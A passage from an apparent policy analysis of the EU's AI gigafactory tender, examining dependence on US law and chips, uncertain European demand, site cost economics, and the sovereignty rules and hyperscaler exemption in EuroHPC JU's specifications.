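The best-known case is that of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. The Commission cites this as proof that the danger is real. Microsoft acknowledges that he lost access but says it never stopped serving the court itself. Even by Microsoft's description, a US foreign-policy decision left an official in Europe without his work email.

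American law also applies to data that American companies store in Europe. Under the CLOUD Act, US authorities with a valid warrant can make a provider hand over data for a criminal case, wherever its servers are. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect intelligence on foreigners abroad. In 2025, a Microsoft representative told the French Senate under oath that the company could not rule out French data going to US authorities without French permission. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, identifies CLOUD Act orders and sanctions as the two legal risks behind the Commission's proposal.

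A European supplier can also come under American ownership. The Commission's example is Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company that the American firm Kyndryl planned to buy. Solvinity supports the system that 16.5 million people in the Netherlands use to prove their identity to the tax office and other public bodies.

The danger comes from China as well as the United States. When the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, the dispute disrupted supplies to European industry. China has also limited exports of minerals that the technology sector needs, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

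For the gigafactories, American export controls on chips matter most. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration's Commerce Department published a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It let ten EU member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, go on buying advanced chips almost freely. It limited the other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, to roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country through 2027, unless the buyer obtained special authorisation.

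A medium-sized gigafactory must eventually reach 75,000 H100-equivalents, so a single one would probably have exceeded that ceiling. Ten of the eighteen governments in the joint purchase were in the restricted group. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and it never limited a European purchase. But it showed that one American agency could decide which EU countries may build a large AI site.

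In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States agreed to try to ease exports once those requirements were in place. Bonini (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, reported that the Commission had since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories. These arrangements make supply more likely but also confirm that it comes with conditions.

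A gigafactory full of American chips still depends on America, which is an obvious difficulty for supporters. Their best answer is that owning chips carries different risks from renting a service. A cloud provider can close an account within a day, whereas chips already running in Europe would keep working for years after Washington banned further exports, although repairs and software updates might become a problem.

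None of these cases involved the United States cutting a European company or government off from AI computing. The evidence is one official's account, a planned takeover, testimony about what might happen, a dispute over ordinary chips and a rule that never took effect. This is much stronger evidence that access can be cut off than that it is likely to be. The case for building therefore resembles the case for insurance, because even a small chance of losing the computing behind hospitals, ministries and factories may justify a lot of spending. The right amount depends on how likely such a loss is, which nobody can estimate well.

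### Why private builders want a first customer

An AI data centre costs billions before it earns anything, and lenders want to know who will use it. In the United States, that user is often a frontier developer. The Berlin think tank interface describes relying on such an anchor customer as one of the industry's two basic business models. Europe has few companies of that kind, which critics also cite as an argument against the plan.

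Most of the companies that can promise demand for data centres in Europe are American. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent large amounts of space before it opens, and the European Commission expects them to account for 65% of European demand by 2028. Smaller European cloud firms have to rent what is left, on worse terms. Mistral has warned that a shortage of data-centre capacity could hold back AI in Europe.

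The Commission's most persuasive precedent is the American government's purchasing of cloud services. In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon's cloud business a $600 million contract. A fifteen-year contract worth billions followed, which Amazon shared with Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. According to the Commission, such contracts gave the companies steady revenue and paid them to develop very secure services, which they brought to Europe just as demand there was beginning to grow.

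EuroHPC JU hopes to play a similar part for the gigafactories. Members of the European Parliament made the same case when they asked for extra research money to guarantee purchases. Companies expressed interest through the 77 informal proposals submitted in 2025. But many of them hope to sell computing time to the public or use it cheaply, so their interest is not independent support for the argument.

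The American precedent fits only partly. The EU's firm commitment of €1 billion is larger than the CIA's first contract, but EuroHPC JU would spread it over as many as seven new sites. Amazon already had a working cloud business with many private customers in 2013, so the CIA's money helped a market leader grow. Advance purchases also don't lower the price of electricity, which can be two or three times as high in the EU as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited by the Associated Press.

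RAND's forecast is a further reason for caution. If Europe reaches 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030, the seven gigafactories, with a required total of 600,000, would supply less than a fifth of that capacity. Other builders evidently plan to supply the rest. Supporters would be more convincing if they argued only that private investors will build AI data centres in Europe but, without European demand, will build many of them for American tenants.

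### Three goals under one word

Supporters use "sovereignty" for at least three goals. One is security of supply, the ability to keep computing during a political or trade dispute. Another is industrial competitiveness, with European firms developing and selling more of the technology. A third is the power to set and enforce rules for AI. The European Commission's June paper includes all three in its definition of technological sovereignty, along with control over data. The tender's definition is narrower and has exceptions.

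The features of the plan do not serve these goals equally:

| Feature | Goal it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Sites in member states, with a lead company under EU ownership | Security of supply |
| Chips from Europe or "like-minded countries", and measures against dependence on one supplier | Security of supply |
| Free computing time for small and growing firms | Competitiveness |
| A quarter of the final score for price | Competitiveness |
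| Option to buy some hardware from start-ups and scale-ups | Competitiveness |
| EU standards for AI that users develop at the sites | Power to set rules |

The first two goals conflict. A company that wants to compete in AI next year needs the best chips at the lowest price, which today usually means American ones. Security of supply would favour more European hardware, even if it were slower or more expensive. The Council tried to meet both goals in the regulation, under which EuroHPC JU's systems should rely "as far as possible" on a European supply chain while using the best components available.

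european.cloud (2026) reported that the tender's criteria for judging bids include measures against supplier lock-in. The Commission also wants to use the gigafactories' demand to encourage a European AI chip industry through its proposed Chips Act 2.0. That could improve security of supply in the long run, but it will not put competitive European chips in the first sites.

For now, the EU is seeking security partly through closer ties with the United States, the country it depends on. In June 2026 it signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on technology supply chains, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). To make Europe more competitive, the Commission wants European providers to raise their share of the cloud and AI computing market from about 15% to 30% by 2035, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services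 to double market share*. Foreign companies would still hold most of the market if that target were met.

Of the arguments for building the gigafactories, the one about the power to set rules has the least to do with the sites. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform promises that AI from the gigafactories will follow EU standards on data protection, safety, security and ethics. But the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, already covers models that companies place on the European market. A developer serving that market cannot avoid the law by training its model in Texas.

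There is a better argument that computing power gives the EU regulatory power. According to Shelton, US President Donald Trump has made clear that he intends to use America's economic weight to influence how the EU regulates American technology. A government that fears losing its cloud services may hesitate to fine the company that provides them. With enough capacity at home, it could enforce its laws with less fear of retaliation. That would require only enough European computing to keep essential services running, and most of those services do not need a site that can train the largest models.

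### National sites or a few shared ones

Supporters also disagree about where the sites should go. Under the regulation, each government pays its share of a site on its own territory, whereas the comparison with CERN suggested a project that many countries would share. Governments therefore have little reason to help fund a site in a neighbouring country instead of seeking one at home. If each of the seven sites stood in a single country, at least eleven of the eighteen governments in the joint purchase would host none.

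Spreading computing capacity across more sites makes each site smaller. The same 600,000 H100-equivalents would give four sites 150,000 each, twice the final minimum for a medium-sized gigafactory. Members of the European Parliament wanted both a balanced geographical distribution to count in a bid's favour and a legal minimum of more than 100,000 advanced processors per site. The Council adopted neither proposal, although it does allow cross-border sites.

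RAND argues for a different kind of sharing, in which developers train one model across several data centres. Electricity companies are often more willing to supply multiple smaller sites than one very large one, and the operators can apply for grid connections in several countries at once. Pooling adds no chips, but it would let governments keep their national sites and still combine them for a training run too large for any one of them.

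## The case that Europe lacks customers more than chips

Pooling several sites for one enormous training run makes sense only if someone in Europe needs a run that large. In *Built for Purpose*, Hess and Sieker (2025) doubt that there are enough such customers. Their respective employers, the think tank interface and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, published the study in October 2025. Hess and Sieker think the Commission blames Europe's lag in AI mainly on a shortage of computing and has given too little thought to who would use the new sites.

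Those who make this case accept that computing is scarce, but they list it as only one of three reasons Europe trains so few leading models. The other two are a lack of AI specialists and tighter legal limits on training data, which more chips would not remove.

### What the study counted

To find potential customers, Hess and Sieker looked at who trains very large models. Using Epoch AI's estimates and their own research, they counted 36 models that had taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. American developers had trained 28, Asian developers six, and Mistral two. Five companies accounted for 25 of the American models.

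They then mapped the data centres. From public information and an Epoch AI dataset, Hess and Sieker listed existing and planned AI sites in the United States and Europe, generally those with more than 30,000 chips, and recorded who runs each one and who uses it. Their tables have 47 entries, some of which are successive phases of one site:

| Who uses the site | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
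| The company that built it | 15 | 0 |
| One large customer | 8 | 3 |
| Many customers | 11 | 10 |

OpenAI is the customer in seven of the 11 entries with one large customer. Three of the 11 are in Europe. Two are phases of a French campus for Mistral, and the third is an OpenAI site in Norway. Hess and Sieker conclude that only leading AI developers generate enough work for a gigafactory. Mistral was the only such company in Europe, and it already had a builder for its campus.

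The map is better evidence of what companies intend than of what they will build. Many of the projects had only been announced, and the authors found no chip count for about half of the entries. Still, private builders in Europe seem to have reached a similar view of the market, since ten of their 13 entries are sites with many customers.

### Two ways to fill a site

A gigafactory could rely on one or a few anchor customers, usually developers training large models. Such a customer needs one tightly connected cluster. It has its own engineers and software, so it wants little from the operator beyond well-run hardware. Because it buys in bulk for years ahead, it can demand a low price. The operator can choose a location mainly for its land and electricity. But if the customer leaves or goes bankrupt, the site loses most of its income.

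The alternative is to serve many smaller clients. Hess and Sieker's examples include health start-ups training diagnostic tools on patient data, car-industry suppliers predicting when machines will fail, and banks looking for fraud. Such clients need fewer chips, often at irregular times. The operator has to divide the site safely among them, but it does not need every chip on one network. Much of the work could run at several smaller sites. Software and staff matter more, because many clients need ready-made tools, help getting started and continuing support. Being close to an industry may also help. Hess and Sieker suggest building up demand by sector, such as cars in Germany, or health and media in Spain.

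Hess and Sieker recommend this second model for Europe, although the gigafactories would then compete with both neoclouds and the AI factories. Neoclouds are young companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Many started in cryptocurrency mining, and they are often cheap and quick. Some of the leading ones, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so customers can already avoid American suppliers. Start-ups and small firms can use the AI factories free of charge. Hess and Sieker advise the gigafactories to compete on service and to take commercial work that is too large or too urgent for the AI factories.

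Their case for the second model is weaker than their case against the first. They show convincingly that large European customers are scarce, but they recommend the second model even though they call demand from its smaller clients "difficult to assess".

EuroHPC JU drew on both models in its tender. The minimum sizes suit an anchor customer, while the finished services that make up 40–50% of the public buyers' first hours suit smaller clients. A consortium may start with a few large customers, which can include American cloud companies, if it has a dated plan to reach a wider range of European users. EuroHPC JU evidently sees the two models as stages in a single site's development.

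### What the public machines show

The AI factories are too new to test this argument. According to *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a slide presentation from March, they were to start operating gradually during the year. EuroHPC JU's older supercomputers have a longer record. In a January presentation, EuroHPC JU (2026) reported awarding 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects since December 2021. A node is one of the many computers that make up a supercomputer.

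The average award was about 62,000 node hours, or seven nodes running for a year. If each node had four AI chips, a common arrangement, that would be 28 chips. A large gigafactory would need about 1,400 such projects at once to fill the 40,000 H100-equivalents of its first phase, and about 3,500 to fill the final 100,000. Since many of the chips in these supercomputers are slower than an H100, and some nodes have none, the number of projects needed would probably be higher.

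This comparison is rough because most of the projects were scientific, the size of the machines limited what anyone could ask for, and some awards were much larger than the average. The total also measures time awarded, not time used, and excludes rejected applicants. Still, the comparison gives an idea of how many ordinary users a gigafactory would need.

Waiting times complicate the picture. The March presentation lists the following routes to the supercomputers, apart from a separate set for industry:

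| Type of access | Application rounds | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and software development | monthly | 2 weeks |
| AI and data-intensive science | bimonthly | 1 month |
| Regular large projects | twice a year | 4 months |
| Extremely large projects | twice a year | 6 months |

If the rounds are evenly spaced, a team that narrowly misses the deadline for an extremely large project could wait a year for an answer. These are planned review times, so they don't show whether the machines are full. But a company that needs chips next week will rent them elsewhere and never appear in EuroHPC JU's figures. Slow access may therefore hide some demand that a commercially run gigafactory could serve. EuroHPC JU has created quicker routes with less paperwork for companies' AI work, including one called "fast lane".

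The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, has found problems at EuroHPC JU, but they are weak evidence about demand. Its report on the 2024 accounts found that the first AI factories had taken priority over other investments, several of which EuroHPC JU cancelled or postponed. At the end of that year, 14 of the 39 posts EuroHPC JU had received in 2021 were still vacant. Private members had contributed only €2.8 million towards a target of €900 million for 2021–2027.

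The auditors attributed the last figure to rules that barred private members from contributing to supercomputers and AI factories, which make up about 70% of EuroHPC JU's activities. The figure therefore does not prove that industry is uninterested. The findings raise more doubt about whether EuroHPC JU has the staff to manage seven large contracts than about whether the sites will find users.

### Growing demand, but for whose chips?

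AI companies need computing to run models as well as to train them. Hess and Sieker point out that running a model, known as inference, can become the largest cost of a widely used one. The cost rises with the amount of text a model processes, and "reasoning" models write long intermediate steps before they answer. Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can use even more computing. Operators can also spread inference over several sites. Europe could therefore need a great deal of computing without another developer like Mistral, and a count of large training runs would miss most of that need.

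Supporters can fairly say that forecasts based on the AI of 2025 are likely to be too low, but growth in the use of AI does not automatically bring customers to a gigafactory. When a German insurer pays for ChatGPT, OpenAI decides which data centre handles its requests. The gigafactory benefits only if OpenAI or its cloud provider rents space there, or if the insurer rents chips there to run a different model. The Commission expects three American companies to account for most European data-centre demand by 2028, so much of the market may depend on their choices.

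Surveys of AI adoption are a poor guide to how many chip-hours European firms buy directly. They usually count the firms that use AI in some form, so an office where staff draft emails with a chatbot counts as much as a carmaker that trains its own models. Adoption could double while direct purchases of chip-hours hardly change.

Mistral has warned of a lack of data-centre capacity, but the gigafactories will not enter the market before 2028, and other builders are trying to fill the gap sooner. Hess and Sieker list plans by Sesterce, a French provider, for two sites in eastern France that would each have 500,000 H100-equivalents by 2030. Together they would exceed the 600,000 that EuroHPC JU requires of all seven gigafactories combined. Sesterce may never build them at that size. If several such plans succeed and demand disappoints, though, Hess and Sieker expect a price war in which the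 gigafactories could struggle.

### What an empty site costs

Most of a gigafactory's costs are the same whether or not anyone uses it. The cost of each hour sold is roughly

cost per hour = (K ÷ L + F) ÷ (8,760 × u) + E

where K is the price of the equipment per H100-equivalent, L is its useful life in years, F is the yearly cost of buildings, staff and upkeep, u is the share of hours sold, and E is the electricity for an hour's work. There are 8,760 hours in a year.

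For illustration, suppose that K is €30,000, F is €3,000 and E is €0.15 (1.5 kilowatts at €0.10 per kilowatt-hour). Leaving out interest and profit, the costs are:

| Share of hours sold | Equipment lasts 5 years | Equipment lasts 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €1.29 | €1.80 |
| 70% | €1.62 | €2.27 |
| 50% | €2.20 | €3.12 |
| 30% | €3.57 | €5.10 |

A half-empty site whose chips last three years costs almost two and a half times as much per hour as a busy site whose chips last five. Even chips that still work reach the end of their useful life when newer chips do the same work so cheaply that customers will no longer pay enough for the old ones.

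Falling prices can make even a busy site lose money. If the operator charges €2.00 an hour in the first year and must cut its price by 25% a year to compete with newer chips, it earns an average of €1.22 an hour over five years, less than its cost of €1.29 an hour with 90% of the hours sold. If computing stays scarce and the price holds at €2.00, the same site breaks even with only 56% of its hours sold, or 80% if the equipment lasts three years.

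The public purchase reduces the operator's risk but does not remove it. At €2.00 an hour, the €80 million a year that a large site can receive in its first phase would buy about 11% of the hours on 40,000 H100-equivalents. To break even in the example, the operator would have to sell another 44–69% of its hours to private customers.

The price of electricity affects these sums less than occupancy does. Doubling it would add €0.15 to the cost of an hour, whereas a fall in occupancy from 90% to 50% would add €0.91 if the equipment lasts five years. A late grid connection is a greater risk, because each chip delivered but left without power loses €500 in value a month in the five-year example, or €20 million a month for 40,000 H100-equivalents. A four-month delay would cost as much as the public buyers pay in a year.

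EuroHPC JU has tried to reduce this danger. Power for the first phase must be ready when the site opens, but the guideline amounts are fairly modest, at 15–30 megawatts for a medium-sized site and 20–50 for a large one. For the expansion, bidders must supply grid agreements and studies confirming that the capacity is available. They must also give dates for equipment that takes a long time to obtain, such as transformers, and test their budgets against hardware delays and a 20% rise or fall in electricity prices.

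### Customer commitments in the tender

Hess and Sieker asked policymakers to require demand estimates from every bidder, backed by evidence such as letters of intent. EuroHPC JU now does much of this. Bidders must analyse the market, identify their customers and show early interest through letters of intent, memoranda of understanding or signed contracts. They must also explain how they would cope with weak demand, price pressure from competitors and too much reliance on a few buyers. But a letter of intent usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy, and EuroHPC JU sets no minimum share of capacity that customers must have reserved.

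Customer commitments also carry little weight in the final score. They are one of four elements in the mark for business model and market strategy, which is worth at most five of the 100 points. A bid needs three of those five to stay in the competition, so the best evidence of customers can put a bidder no more than two points ahead of a rival that barely passes. By comparison, a bidder for a medium-sized site gains five points by promising 50,000 H100-equivalents in the first phase instead of 25,000.

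This weakens the reply that the sites will start small and grow with demand. A consortium can start small, and if it found few customers in the first phase, it would not yet have paid for all the chips in the second. But bids score higher if they start larger, and the consortium also needs land and a grid connection that can support the full site. The expansion begins when more public money becomes available, whether or not the first chips are in use.

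One of EuroHPC JU's technical tests is whether chips are more than 85% busy during training. This measures how efficiently chips work on a job they already have, not demand for computing, so a site could meet the target with half of its chips switched off.

### The data that would settle it

The most useful evidence before the sites open would be the share of first-phase capacity that private customers have agreed to pay for whether or not they use it, for how long, and at what price. In the example, a site whose equipment lasts five years would cover its costs if private customers contracted for about half of its capacity at €2.00 an hour, on top of the public purchase. Hess and Sieker would then have much less reason to worry about empty sites. If one American company held most of those contracts, the site would be full, but they would still be right that European demand was too small to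 fill it.

Once the sites are running, the operators could publish the hours available, sold and used each month, separating paying customers from free users. Free use shows that people find the computing useful, but not that anyone would pay what it costs. For the AI factories, EuroHPC JU could publish occupancy, how many applications it rejects for lack of capacity, and the time from application to first use. Full machines and many good applications turned away would be strong evidence that Europe is short of chips.

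Some of this information will exist but may not become public. A governance body made up of the Commission and the funding governments will regularly monitor what types of users each gigafactory has. EuroHPC JU treats the bids as confidential and may withhold unit prices even after choosing the winners.

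## Whether the sites would be free of foreign control

One way to fill a gigafactory is to rent much of it to the American companies that Europe wants to rely on less. Two organisations that want Europe to control more of its own computing have objected to this, one before the tender opened and one after.

### Two critics who share the goal

Open Future's analysis, published on 9 September 2026, starts from the bidders' need for customers, who do not have to be European. Few firms can commit to so much computing. Open Future expects them to include some of the hyperscalers, the companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google) that run the largest cloud computing services. The plan aims to reduce these same companies' dominance in Europe. Open Future acknowledges that EuroHPC JU saw the danger, since bidders must plan to widen their customer base.

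Open Future also objects that building very large sites ahead of demand assumes European companies, researchers and public bodies will need computing of this kind and size. It argues that the investment itself steers European AI towards such computing. This objection would apply even if every customer were European.

The European AI Forum speaks for more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs through national associations. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) is a letter of 2 March to EuroHPC JU's Governing Board and the Commission, sent almost five months before the tender opened. The Forum supports the gigafactories, but it asked for two safeguards:

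- EuroHPC JU should assess whether a non-European hyperscaler's part in a consortium would create lasting dependence, and should reject any consortium that such a company dominates or controls.
- The sites should reserve capacity for European users, with start-ups, small firms and research institutes first in line. Others should get in only with prior approval, and only where this demonstrably serves Europe's strategic interests.

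The Forum warned that without these safeguards, Europe could spend billions strengthening the dependence it wants to escape. The Forum's members would gain from priority access, so the letter is partly a request for computing time, but the warning may still be right. Readers can check it against the rules that EuroHPC JU later wrote.

### What the tender means by sovereignty

For the tender, EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the EU's ability to "master key technologies and maintain autonomous control and oversight" of a gigafactory. It says sovereignty matters commercially as well as politically, because companies and public bodies will move their most sensitive work to a gigafactory only if they are certain that their data and models will stay under their own control and beyond the reach of foreign jurisdictions.

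The rules become weaker further down the technology:

| Layer | What EuroHPC JU asks for | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A lead company under EU control | Condition of entry |
| Location | A site and operator in a member state | Condition of entry |
| Law and data | Core data kept in the EU, under a member state's jurisdiction | Required, assessed in the scoring |
| Operation | Core technical work by the site's own staff in the EU | Required, assessed in the scoring |
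| Software | European cloud and AI software within four years of opening | Expected, assessed in the scoring |
| Chips | European chips by Phase 2 | Encouraged |

### Who may own and lead a site

Every consortium must appoint a Coordinator, the company or public body that leads the project and signs the contracts. The Coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU, and EU entities or citizens must control it. EuroHPC JU defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence, whether or not anyone uses that ability. It can take six forms:

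- majority ownership, added up through every layer of holding companies to the ultimate owners;
- special voting rights, such as a veto;
- corporate governance, such as the power to choose the board;
- commercial links, such as a very long supply contract on which the company depends;
- financial links, such as loans that let a lender demand concessions;
- any other source of control.

A company can fail this test even if EU owners directly hold most of its shares. In one of EuroHPC JU's examples, EU companies and an EU citizen directly hold 80% of a company's shares, but non-EU owners further up the chain control 60%, so the company counts as foreign-controlled. The power to block decisions can also be enough. If a company needs a 75% majority to approve its budget, an American investor with 26% could block the budget, and the company would probably fail the test.

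But the test applies to the Coordinator, which need not be the company that owns the site. EuroHPC JU expects many bidders to set up a new company for the project, and the Coordinator may be either that company or one of its shareholders. The specifications set no minimum shareholding, so as worded they would allow a European firm with 10% of the project company to be Coordinator while foreign investors held the other 90%. EuroHPC JU does require the Coordinator to have real decision-making power and not be merely an administrative intermediary. A 10% shareholder could have that power only if the other owners agreed to give it up, so control would depend more on the shareholders' agreement than on the Coordinator's nationality.

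The Hosting Entity, which operates the site, faces a lighter rule. It must be established in a member state but is not explicitly required to have European owners, so the Irish or German subsidiary of an American cloud company could apparently qualify. Evaluators might well give such a bid a lower score, because EuroHPC JU also wants the infrastructure to be independent of third-country entities.

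Other members of a consortium may come from any of the 64 countries and territories on EuroHPC JU's list, which it may still update. Of these, 37 are outside the EU, including the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. China is not on the list, but eligibility depends on where a company is established, so the EU subsidiary of a Chinese firm might be able to join.

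EuroHPC JU therefore adopted only part of the European AI Forum's first request. A hyperscaler cannot control the Coordinator but can join the consortium. EuroHPC JU does not separately test whether the hyperscaler's presence would create lasting dependence, although bidders earn marks for avoiding lock-in to one supplier.

### How the Council tightened the ownership rules

The Commission sent its proposal for the regulation to the Council of the European Union in July 2025. National officials met six times between 24 July and 27 November to revise it. The Council's secretariat listed the main changes in a note of 28 November for the ministers' December meeting, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). One was "stronger safeguards" on consortium members from countries outside EuroHPC JU. The stated purpose was to protect the EU's strategic assets,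 interests, autonomy, security and defence from threats.

Under the revised text, a country's companies could take part only if the country

- belonged to EuroHPC JU;
- was associated with the EU's research or digital programmes; or
- did not otherwise conflict with the EU's security and defence interests.

The Council of the European Union kept these safeguards almost unchanged in the final regulation of January 2026. It also kept a large exception, under which the restrictions do not, in principle, apply to companies from countries that have signed a cooperation agreement on gigafactories, "or a similar agreement", with the EU. The European AI Forum quoted the restriction in its letter but left out the exception.

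EuroHPC JU then interpreted the law broadly. It admits companies from all members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which lets in American firms. It also counts existing trade and technology partnerships, and the American-led Pax Silica declaration, as cooperation agreements. EuroHPC JU says that the EU may not be able to supply everything a gigafactory needs, and that this interpretation sets no precedent for later tenders. The concern about supply is reasonable, since no European company makes a competitive alternative to the leading AI chips. Still, the 2025 safeguards now exclude few of the countries whose companies would be likely to bid.

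The tender is stricter than the law in one respect. The regulation accepts a Coordinator controlled by people "established" in the EU, which could include an American investor who lives in Paris. EuroHPC JU requires those people to be citizens of a member state, although dual nationals count as EU citizens.

### Whose law reaches the data

For the core of a site, EuroHPC JU wants all data stored and processed in the EU and subject to a member state's jurisdiction. This includes logs and telemetry, the data that equipment automatically reports about its own use. It also wants the infrastructure to be immune from interference under foreign laws that apply outside their own country, such as the American CLOUD Act.

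No contract with EuroHPC JU can release a company from the law of its home country. If an American member of a consortium held readable data, an American court could order it to hand the data over, and the company would have to break either the order or the contract. The practical protection is to keep such a company from ever holding the data or its decryption keys. EuroHPC JU asks bidders to describe their encryption and key management. It also assesses plans for separate zones for sensitive work, with their own keys and monitoring and, in some cases, no connection to other networks.

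In one of its most specific passages on data, EuroHPC JU demands protection from the courts and security services of "ineligible third countries", but the United States is on the list of eligible countries. Read literally, the passage would protect data from a Chinese court but not from an American one. EuroHPC JU refers elsewhere to all non-EU laws, so it probably intended the wider protection. The contracts would need to include it explicitly, because an American company could otherwise argue for the narrower reading.

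### Who runs the machines

A foreign company that owns no part of a site can still have great influence over it if the company's engineers hold the administrator passwords. EuroHPC JU therefore wants qualified staff of the Coordinator or the Hosting Entity to do the core technical work inside the EU. That work includes running the hardware and cloud software, assigning jobs to chips, handling data, controlling privileged access and restoring services after a failure.

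EuroHPC JU "strictly" prohibits consortia from subcontracting core operations or data processing to entities established outside the EU, though they may subcontract other work to foreign companies. A consortium could not, for example, have engineers in Seattle administer its site in Spain.

The ban does not clearly exclude the Spanish subsidiary of the same American company, because it depends on where the subcontractor is established, not on who owns it. Workers temporarily transferred to the operator by a foreign parent company also count as the operator's own personnel. They would work in Europe, but their employment contracts would still be with the foreign company. For work that needs the highest assurance, who owns the operator and where a few senior administrators have worked before could matter as much as where the control room is located.

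### Software and chips

EuroHPC JU expects each consortium to replace foreign cloud and AI software gradually. Within the fourth year after opening, the site should run on software that is "European-based and controlled", and open-source where that meets performance and market needs. Open-source code helps because the operator can keep using and repairing it if the supplier withdraws.

A site that opened at the end of 2028 could bring in the European software as late as the end of 2032, when only one of the five years of guaranteed public payments would remain. EuroHPC JU assesses the plans for this work but at one point calls it an "elective development". A consortium that set up its site with an American company's software and later missed the deadline would have failed to meet an expectation, but whether it had also breached its contract would depend on how the contract made its plan binding.

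EuroHPC JU hardly tries to end the dependence on foreign chips. It encourages bidders to consider European chips by Phase 2, but lets them decide whether those chips are mature and competitive enough. Its list of reference chips has 11 models, all from American companies: eight from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google. Bidders may offer other chips if they calculate the performance score themselves.

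Much of the effort goes into making American supply more reliable. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, as Bonini reported. Bidders can also earn marks for their own letters of intent with global suppliers and for showing how they will comply with export controls. The Council of the European Union empowered EuroHPC JU to negotiate framework contracts that the consortia could use to buy scarce parts such as AI processors. These measures may help with shortages and prices, but none of them would override an American export ban.

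A chip supplier may join a consortium, but the Council then requires stronger safeguards against conflicts of interest, because a supplier with a say in the project could favour its own products.

Better plans for independence would add little to a bid's final score. The criterion for "EU added value", which includes technological sovereignty, is worth 6 points out of 100. A bid needs at least 3.5 of those points to stay in the competition, so an excellent plan can gain only 2.5 points over one that barely passes. A bidder would lose the same amount by charging about 11% more than the cheapest rival. Sovereignty also counts towards three technical criteria (concept, quality of service and supply chain), but together they are worth only another 6.2 points and cover many other things.

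### The exception for large customers

The most important exception is for anchor customers. EuroHPC JU allows a consortium to sell capacity to "global service providers and international industrial partners", and names hyperscalers as an example. These customers may keep control of how they run the capacity they rent and of the services they sell on it. Those services are exempt from the sovereignty and data-residency conditions that apply to the rest of the site.

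The specifications do not limit the share of a site that such customers may take. EuroHPC JU describes large cloud companies as especially useful in Phase 1, but the exemption does not end with that phase.

The exemption does not cover user screening. Each site must check requests for access, and EuroHPC JU applies this rule to the whole facility "without exception", including capacity that a hyperscaler resells. If a proposed agreement with a foreign entity might raise concerns about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security, the site's Public Governance Body, made up of the Commission and the governments that fund the site, must approve it first.

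Screening determines who uses the chips, but not whose software runs on them or which country's courts can demand the data. It may also be hard to carry out, because the operator would need either the names of a cloud company's customers or a reliable way to audit the company's own checks. Cloud companies have many customers, some of whom rent computing for only a few hours, and may not want to give their names to a competing operator.

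### A site that sells half its capacity

Suppose a large site opens with 40,000 H100-equivalents and rents 20,000 of them to an American cloud company for five years. The company resells the capacity to its own customers. The tender would treat the two halves as follows:

| Rule | American company's half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Chips located in the EU | Applies | Applies |
| Underlying facility run by the site's own staff | Applies | Applies |
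| Protection against leaks in the underlying infrastructure | Applies | Applies |
| Screening of end users | Applies | Applies |
| Data kept in the EU, under EU jurisdiction | Exempt | Applies |
| Cloud services run by the site's own staff | Exempt | Applies |
| Move to European software | Exempt | Expected |

General EU laws, such as those on data protection and AI, apply within their own legal scope. The exemption changes only the extra conditions in the tender.

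The gigafactory would add little legal protection for a German engineering firm that rented computing from the American company. The firm's data would be in a European building under a European lead company, but its account would be with an American provider, which would also choose the software. American authorities could use a CLOUD Act warrant to obtain the data, just as they could if it were in the provider's own data centre in Frankfurt, and American sanctions could lead the provider to close the account.

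Europe would still gain something. If the consortium owned the chips and the American company left, the chips would stay in place and the consortium could rent them to someone else. The exemption would also not affect public users as long as they bought their computing hours from the site's own services.

The boundary between the halves is less clear than in the table. The site's staff must run the "underlying" facility, while the customer controls its "specific compute capacity". Either description could cover administering the servers. Whoever administers them can restart them and install software on them, so the contract would have to assign that task.

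The American company's half could also help the consortium win selection and receive more EU money. EuroHPC JU counts all of a site's chips when it scores size, whoever uses them. The 17% cap on the EU's contribution is also based on the cost of the whole computing infrastructure. If the consortium spent €1.2 billion on equipment for both halves, the EU could pay the full €200 million available for Phase 1. If only the half under the sovereignty rules counted, the cap would be €102 million. Renting out half of the site would therefore let the consortium sell about twice as much computing time to public buyers. The EU's money would still buy computing time for public users, so it would not directly subsidise the American company.

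This falls well short of the European AI Forum's second request. Only users from the EU and associated countries can use the public buyers' hours, but customers worldwide can use the rest of the capacity, subject to screening.

### The case for letting them in

The best argument for the exception is that a site might not exist without it. In the earlier cost example, the operator of a large site had to sell 44–69% of its hours to private customers, in addition to the public purchase, to break even. One hyperscaler could buy most of those hours on a long contract, and banks would probably lend against that contract. If European demand is as low as Hess and Sieker think, a rule that excluded American customers could prevent the whole site from being built, including the European half.

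EuroHPC JU also lets a site become independent in stages. A consortium may begin with American customers, software and chips, but it must present a dated plan to attract more European users and bring in European software. This is a sensible answer to a real shortage if the later stages happen, but there are reasons to doubt that they would happen by themselves. A customer that pays half the bills has a strong bargaining position when its contract comes up for renewal. Users also build their own tools around the first software they are given, so replacing it becomes more expensive each year.

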